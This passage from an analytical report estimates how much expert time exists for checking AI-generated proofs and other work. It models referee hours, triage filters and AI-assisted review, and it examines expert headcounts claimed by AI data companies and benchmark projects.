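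AI proofs can be even less attractive to check. The website that collects Erdős problems has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. Payment might help. The organisers of First Proof offered referees modest research funding and still needed several rounds of invitations to find 30 for AI proofs (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

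### Hours per judgement

Some evaluations of professional work allow little time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked legal experts to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even when the reference documents were over 100 pages long. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI systems on freelance projects, set limits of 20 or 30 minutes. That was usually enough because the AI work often had glaring errors, but the paper predicts that evaluations will take longer as AI work improves. In *GDPval* (2025), experts took over an hour on average to compare pieces of work from their own occupation.

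Reviewing a journal paper takes several hours. Aczel and colleagues assumed six, after finding surveys that gave 5 to 8.5. *Scientific sinkhole* reports a median of four hours for a first review and two for a second, and *The political economy of academic publishing* reports an average of 7.35 hours among Austrian social scientists. All these times are self-reported. Reinstein (2025) reports in *Inside The Unjournal* that evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public assessments of research papers, took 9.6 hours on average, with individual times ranging from 3 to 32 hours.

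Such reviews often don't establish that a proof is correct. Rowland (2024), a mathematician who has refereed over 90 papers, says in *How to referee a math paper* that he usually can't certify a paper or find an error in the few days "or, more realistically, hours" he can spare.

First Proof's second batch gives a rough estimate of the time needed to referee an AI-written proof. Its 30 referees assessed 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, mainly at a two-day meeting in June 2026, with two or three referees per solution. At eight hours a day, the meeting provided 480 referee-hours for 78 to 117 reports, or about four to six hours per report. If the work had filled all five days set aside for grading, the figure could be as high as 15 hours.

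Longer proofs can take far more time. Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days on one of Astra's proofs, or about 80 hours each, including the rewriting. The assumed 20 hours lies between these cases, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The formula requires the mean time per judgement, which can be much higher than a typical time. If half the items took 6 hours and half took 80, the mean would be 43. Number theory's 11,900 hours would then cover about 140 items, fewer than half the 300 in the example.

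Two judges per item are often too few. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI grading on university-level proofs, assigned two experts to each problem where possible and added a third when they disagreed. Referees also disagreed often in First Proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) set aside one system's error-filled solutions and kept only those on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. If nearly half of all items needed a third judge, the average would be about 2.5 judges per item. Kovanis and colleagues used the same number for journals.

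### Replacing the assumptions

The table repeats the example with values from these sources. The share and weekly hours come from the busiest biomedical reviewers, and the share is near the top of its 1.4% to 4.3% range.

| Term | First version | With sourced values | Status of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 37,000 | 37,000 | Modelled, assuming half are alive |
| Share able and willing | 10% | 4% | Modelled |
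| Hours a week | 4 | 4.5 | Modelled |
| Weeks a year | 46 | 47 | Modelled |
| **Oversight hours** | 681,000 | 313,000 | Modelled |
| Number theory's 1.75% | 11,900 | 5,500 | Modelled |
| Hours per judgement | 20 | 6 (short proof) or 80 (long proof) | Modelled |
| Judges per item | 2 | 2.5 | Assumed |
| **Items a year** | 300 | 365 short or 27 long | Modelled |

The supply of hours falls by more than half, but the length of the proofs has a larger effect on how many can be judged. Compared with the first version, number theorists could judge more short proofs but less than a tenth as many long ones.

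The pool may also be too small, because it leaves out active authors below the top tenth, who may judge just as well. Including all 188,000 active authors would raise the result to about 1,900 short proofs or 140 long ones, assuming the rest are as willing to help as the top tenth.

### Which terms matter most

The terms that deserve most attention are those with the widest plausible ranges. Each row below changes one term of the original example and leaves the others alone:

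| Term | Low-capacity value | High-capacity value | Items a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 18,800 | 188,000 | 150–1,500 |
| Share able and willing | 1.4% | 22% | 42–660 |
| Hours a week | 1.7 | 8 | 130–600 |
| Weeks a year | 39 | 48 | 250–310 |
| Share in number theory | 0.7% | 3.6% | 120–610 |
| Hours per judgement | 80 | 6 | 74–990 |
| Judges per item | 3 | 1 | 200–600 |

The smaller pool is the top tenth of active authors. The 22% is the acceptance rate for journal invitations, and the 1.7 hours a week comes from Ferris State's ten-day limit. The share of specialists who are able and willing has the widest range, followed by the hours per judgement and the size of the pool. The number of weeks a year hardly affects the result.

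A single estimate of 300 items does not show these ranges. Number theorists would judge one item every two years if every term took its low value, and 95,000 a year if every term took its high value. Neither extreme is plausible, because some errors would probably raise the estimate while others lowered it.

A more reasonable range treats the errors as independent. Dividing the high result in each row by the low one, taking logarithms and combining them by the root of the sum of squares gives:

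√(2.3² + 2.8² + 1.5² + 0.2² + 1.6² + 2.6² + 1.1²) ≈ 5.1

The high case is then about 160 times (e^5.1) the low case. The range is centred on 220 items a year, the geometric midpoint of the two extremes, and runs from about 17 to 2,800. If each row's range is a 95% interval, this range is also a 95% interval.

The errors are probably not fully independent. Fewer people can follow a difficult proof, and those who can take longer to judge it and disagree more, so several terms could be unfavourable at once. For such work, the low case could be well below 17.

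The definition of a potential judge can change the conclusion. Kovanis and colleagues used four definitions of a potential reviewer and found that supply exceeded demand by 15% to 249%, depending on the definition.

### Sampling and triage

Experts can check a random sample of answers to estimate how reliable a system is. If they judged 100 of 1,000 AI answers and found 10 wrong, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 5% and 18%. This would take a tenth of the hours needed to check every answer, but it would not show which of the other 900 were wrong, so a mathematician who wants to build on a particular theorem would still need someone to check it.

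Experts may also need training to check only a sample of an AI's work. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants asked to oversee an AI grader began by grading every student's test themselves. Later they suggested focusing on unusual answers and on tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse.

Triage uses software to choose what experts read. In First Proof's third batch, five AI systems attempted ten problems, and 23 of the 50 possible attempts met the pass mark, according to figures in *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Filtering out the failures first would have spared referees much of the reading.

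Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a filter for this purpose. One part of the system breaks a proof into pieces and looks for possible errors. Another part decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. If p is the share of proofs that are valid, r the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and w the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects, then:

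reviews per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − w))

Suppose 5% of proofs are valid. Without a filter, experts would read 20 proofs for each valid one. On research-level problems, the trained filter rejected 62% of invalid proofs while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. A simpler method, in which a model votes several times, rejected 36% under the same limit. At those rates, experts would read about 9 proofs for each valid one with the trained filter and about 14 with voting. Number theorists judging 300 proofs a year would find about 35 valid ones with the trained filter, compared with 15 with no filter.

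Across three sets of problems, the basic filter reduced reviews of invalid proofs by 46% compared with voting, and training increased the reduction to 57%. Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold using problems with known solutions. At the frontier, a developer would first need experts to judge a sample. The filter might then reject more valid proofs than expected if new problems differed from those in the sample.

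*QED* (2026) reports a stricter filter. Its AI verifier passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17, so they had to read only 8% of the candidates. But 17 cases are too few to rule out an error rate as high as about 16%, and the result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

### AI-assisted review and formal proof

AI can also advise experts while they judge. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos before and after seeing an AI system's scores and explanations. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and a measure of their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The improvement in accuracy was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10, when the correct scores came from experts who had not seen the AI's scores.

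No group simply scored the videos a second time, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The paper treats the rise in agreement as separate evidence that the AI helped, but experts who see the same AI scores may move towards them whether or not the scores are right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines this danger and finds that it is difficult to give useful help to people who know that an AI system is usually, but not always, correct.

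Assigning items by the model's confidence avoids some of that influence. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a model was more accurate than human raters when it was confident and less accurate when it was not. Experts could therefore concentrate on the items the model is unsure about. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which the experiment did not test on frontier-level research.

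Repeated AI checks have not yet removed the need for a full reading. For *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), a mathematician and AI systems spent about three days producing a proof and another day repairing it. A second AI system then audited the proof twice, but nobody had completed an independent line-by-line check when the paper appeared.

A formal proof can save more expert time per item. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that OpenAI's ten August results, which all had Lean proofs, left people less to read than one May result that had no Lean proof and that five mathematicians had to digest and rewrite.

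If a Lean proof reduced each judgement from 20 hours to five, number theorists could judge about 1,200 items a year instead of 300. But if only one in twenty can read Lean, and both judges of an item must be able to, the number falls to about 60. Teaching more number theorists to read Lean would then add more capacity than recruiting judges who cannot.

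## How many experts AI data projects have recruited

The share of specialists able and willing to check AI work is the least certain term in the formula for oversight hours. Data companies already hire such people, so the size of their expert networks could help estimate it. But the companies define "expert" differently, and the largest counts probably include many people who have never done any paid work for the company.

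### Five million, 300,000 or 30,000

Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to train and test AI models, used its newsroom in July 2026 to advertise more than five million domain experts. In November, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, went further, writing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the more than five million experts in the network were "getting paid" (Foody, 2026).

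That is hard to believe. Foody put gross sales at $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile written for investors, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of gross revenue, or $150 million to $175 million. Five million people would each have received $30 to $35 that month, the pay for about 20 minutes' work at Mercor's average rate.

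*When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million a day* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), which is about Mercor's payments system, gives the most useful count, more than 30,000 contractors active each week. Sacra, which writes for investors, gives the same weekly number and reports a talent pool of over 300,000, with more than 100,000 contractors hired to date. Contrary Research, which also writes for investors, reports that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. Sacra's 300,000 may count only those who passed an interview, or it may be out of date.

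### The other networks

Other companies' figures have the same problem. Turing and Handshake both began as recruitment businesses, so some of their totals include people who signed up to find an ordinary job. For Surge AI, AI Engineer reports the chief executive's estimate of more than one million contractors, while Sacra's *Surge's Scale Advantage Over Micro1* gives about 50,000 expert contractors.

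Handshake's whole careers site has 20 million users, according to its job advertisement *AI PhD Student Researcher* (2026). An unofficial copy of a Handshake page lists a community of more than 100,000 for its AI work.

| Company | Number | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Over 5 million | Domain experts, probably anyone registered | July 2026 | Mercor |
| Mercor | 468,000 | Applicants evaluated | February 2025 | Contrary Research |
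| Mercor | Over 300,000 | Talent pool | Undated | Sacra |
| Mercor | Over 100,000 | Contractors hired to date | Undated | Sacra |
| Mercor | Over 30,000 | Contractors active each week | May 2026 | Brazeal and Shimozawa |
| Turing | Over 4 million | Engineers, data scientists and PhDs | May 2026 | Turing |
| Surge AI | Over 1 million | Contractors | 2025 | AI Engineer |
| Surge AI | About 50,000 | Expert contractors | Undated | Sacra |
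| Scale AI | Over 900,000 | "Verified" experts on Outlier | Undated | Outlier |
| Handshake | 20 million | Everyone on the careers site | April 2026 | Handshake |
| Handshake | Over 100,000 | Community for AI work | 2026 | Handshake |
| Invisible Technologies | Over 3,000 | Workforce | Undated | Sacra |

These figures are claims by the companies or by investor research, and nobody seems to have audited them. The largest figures for each company's AI network, with 100,000 for Handshake, add up to about 11 million. That is slightly more than the 10.7 million researchers worldwide that UNESCO's growth rate implies for 2024. But the total counts anyone registered with several companies more than once, and it includes many people who are not researchers.

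Turing's four million would be about a fifth of the world's professional developers by JetBrains's estimate. That may be possible for a site where developers have looked for remote jobs since 2018, but the figure doesn't show how many have worked on AI training.

Total payouts suggest that the average member has done little work. The copied Handshake page lists $100 million in payouts, or about $1,000 for each of its 100,000 members. Howard University's *Graduate Employer of the Month* lists pay of about $65–80 an hour and a usual workload of 6–10 hours a week. At those rates, the average member would have worked 13 to 15 hours in total, or about two weeks at the usual hours. Outlier's $600 million comes to $667 for each of its 900,000 experts. Some members must have earned far more than these averages, so many others have probably earned little or nothing.

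### How much work the payouts buy

Dividing Mercor's daily payout by its average hourly pay gives a rough estimate of the hours it buys:

$4 million / $95 = about 42,000 hours a day

That is 15.4 million hours a year, or about 8,800 full-time equivalents at 1,750 hours each. At the 1,885 hours used in the peer-review estimates, it would be about 8,200.

The next table repeats the calculation for earlier payouts. The October 2025 figures come from Contrary Research, and Exame's *Fundada por bolsistas, startup de IA já vale US$ 10 bilhões* (2025) reported nearly the same payout and headcount that month. The $3 million figure comes from a July 2026 Mercor job advertisement.

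| Date | Paid out a day | Average hourly pay | Hours a day | FTE | Hours a week each, for 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 million | $85 | 17,600 | 3,700 | 4.1 |
| May 2026 | $2 million | $95 | 21,100 | 4,400 | 4.9 |
| July 2026, job advertisement | $3 million | $95 | 31,600 | 6,600 | 7.4 |
| July 2026, newsroom | $4 million | $95 | 42,100 | 8,800 | 9.8 |

The last three columns are modelled. October 2025 is the most reliable row because its payout, hourly rate and headcount are all from the same month. The May row combines that month's payout with an hourly rate from the July newsroom page. At the earlier rate of $85, each person would have worked 5.5 hours a week instead of 4.9.

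The rise to nearly ten hours a week may not be real, because the headcount used to calculate it may be too low. Exame reported a network of more than 30,000 people in October 2025, and Mercor's job advertisement still gave that figure in July 2026, after payouts had at least doubled. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* uses the same number for contractors hired during 2025. If each person still worked about five hours a week, a payout of $4 million a day would require about 60,000 people.

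Sacra's revenue figures support the reported payouts. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. If contractors received 60–70% of it, they earned an average of $2.0 million to $2.4 million a day, close to the $2 million reported in May. The $250 million in sales announced in November implies about $5 million a day, enough to pay for 10,600 to 12,400 full-time equivalents at $95 an hour.

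The hourly rate is a weaker input, because Mercor doesn't explain how it calculates the average. Suppose half of its contractors earn $150 an hour and work two hours a week, while the other half earn $40 and work ten. The average contractor's rate is $95, but the average hour costs only $58:

(2 × $150 + 10 × $40) / 12 = $58

A payout of $4 million would then buy about 69,000 hours a day instead of 42,000. But Brazeal and Shimozawa describe bonuses for completed tasks, and counting those as hourly wages makes the estimate of hours too high.

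Some contractors work much more than the average. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a hospital doctor in San Francisco who works 50 to 60 hours a week and spends about ten more on Mercor projects on her days off. A school social worker in Florida spends 20 hours a week on them on top of her full-time job. Both spend far more time on projects than the four hours a week assumed earlier for mathematicians, but journalists may be more likely to interview unusually active contractors.

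The same method gives a rough estimate for Handshake. Its gross revenue from AI training had risen to nearly $1 billion a year, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Assuming Handshake passes on the same 60–70% as Mercor, this revenue would buy 4,300 to 6,200 FTE at $65–80 an hour. That is equivalent to 18,000 to 26,000 active people working eight hours a week each, compared with a community of over 100,000.

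### Who the experts are

None of these companies seems to have published a breakdown of its network by field or research activity, so the number of research-active mathematicians or chemists in these networks is unknown.

The best evidence on credentials comes from a survey of American annotators on Outlier, in Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025):

| Highest qualification | Share of 911 respondents |
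|---|---|
| Doctorate | 9% |
| Master's or professional degree | 32% |
| Bachelor's degree | 44% |
| Associate's degree | 8% |
| High school | 7% |
| Vocational training | 1% |

Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) acknowledges that the company commissioned the study. Scale AI benefits if its annotators look highly qualified, yet fewer than one in ten had a doctorate. The second row is hard to interpret because it combines professional degrees, such as those in medicine and law, with all master's degrees.

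Oxford Economics estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States did data annotation in 2024, after adjusting for those who worked on several platforms. If 9% of them had doctorates, that would be about 18,000 people, or between 14,000 and 22,000 allowing for sampling error. That is equal to about 1% of the 1.65 million research doctorates that American institutions awarded from 1990 to 2024. The estimate of 18,000 assumes that Outlier resembles other platforms, and it predates the rapid growth of Mercor and Handshake.

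The jobs also vary far more than the word "expert" suggests. Mint describes a dermatologist who could earn up to $250 an hour advising on medical software, poets earning up to $150, and a video editor who writes captions for clips. Mercor needs all of them, but counting them doesn't show how many people could judge a new theorem or drug target.

Mercor uses AI to screen applicants in a 20-minute video interview, which they can retake up to three times, according to Contrary Research. Some roles also require a written exercise. This screening may be enough to identify someone who knows ordinary medicine or law, but a short interview is weak evidence that a person can judge frontier-level work. Mint reports that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, so some of the recorded hours may involve little human judgement.

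In April 2026, Turing launched Turing Frontier, a service for more specialised work. It lists job titles such as "Senior MRI Physicist" and "Director of Antibody Discovery and Immunotherapy", which are much closer to what an evaluator needs, but it doesn't give the number of people. A count for each title would be more useful than Turing's total of four million.

### The experts behind AI benchmarks

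Benchmark projects usually give clearer numbers, because they report who wrote the questions or grading criteria. The work also requires far fewer people:

| Benchmark | Experts | How the project chose them | What they produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 | Open call with $500,000 in prizes | 2,500 questions |
| HealthBench | 262 | Physicians from 26 specialties who had practised in 60 countries | 5,000 conversations with 48,562 grading criteria |
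| GDPval | – | At least four years in the occupation, plus interviews and tests | 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations |
| FrontierMath | More than 70 | Mathematicians able to write original, difficult problems | 350 problems |
| APEX | About 100 | Professionals in finance, consulting, law and medicine | 200 cases |

Each case in Mercor's APEX would take a professional one to eight hours, and the average grading rubric has 29 criteria, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI produced HealthBench and GDPval. GDPval's professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, but its headline figures are for tasks and occupations rather than people.

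Even a large group of experts can cover a profession thinly. OpenAI's HealthBench drew on 262 physicians, an average of only about ten per specialty. Ten cardiologists could write sensible criteria for common heart problems, but they might not include anyone who treats a particular rare disease.

**Humanity's Last Exam**, a project of Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, drew contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. They submitted questions with answers, and the organisers kept only those that leading AI models got wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to select the final set.

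In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers later checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figures measure somewhat different things, but either would be a serious error rate for an answer key.

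The filter helps explain how so many errors got through. When a question has a wrong answer key, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question survives. Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 5% had wrong keys. If all 3,500 of those survived, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent for review.

Reviewers should have removed the questions with wrong answers, but their instructions let them skip checking a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A chemist might need an afternoon to find the paper that contradicts an answer. Recruiting a thousand experts wasn't enough, because the project also needed enough hours from people who knew the subject of each question.

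### What recruitment can test

The earlier example assumed that 3,700 mathematicians, a tenth of the pool, would help. Evidence that a data company regularly employed that many research mathematicians would support this assumption. If the company employed only 300, the assumption could still be right, because its customers might not need more.

Companies often have more applicants than work. Handshake warns applicants that invitations depend on its partners' demand and that applying does not guarantee a project. Some projects also limit weekly hours, according to Handshake's *Introduction to the MOVE Program*. In a survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union, 66% said they spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks. This also suggests that counts of active workers can understate supply, though the survey was not limited to experts.

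Mercor's growth is better evidence of how supply responds to demand. By the estimates above, the hours it bought rose about 2.4-fold between October 2025 and July 2026, while average pay rose only 12%, from $85 to $95 an hour. If Mercor had been running out of suitable people, it would probably have had to raise pay much more. This suggests that many more professionals would do this work at about $95 an hour.

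Number theorists or antibody chemists may still be harder to find. Mercor could have hired more people in lower-paid fields while paying much more for a few scarce specialists, without either change showing in the average. Mercor buys 42,000 hours of work a day. In 16 days, that equals the yearly supply from mathematicians assumed in the example, but we don't know how many of Mercor's hours come from mathematicians.

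A company could test the assumed share of researchers who would take part by inviting a random sample from one subfield and offering each a randomly chosen rate of pay. If 4 in 100 accepted at $100 an hour and 12 in 100 at $300, the company would know roughly how many more researchers higher pay would attract. It should then record how many hours those who accepted worked.

Outsiders could estimate how many recruits are active researchers by matching known recruits' names with publication records. Humanity's Last Exam is a good place to start because its paper lists the contributors as authors. An analyst could look up a random 200 of the 1,000 contributors and count how many had published at least three papers in the past five years. If 120 had, about 600 of all the contributors would be research-active by that standard, with a margin of error of about 60. Data companies could do the same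 with their own lists and publish only the totals for each field.
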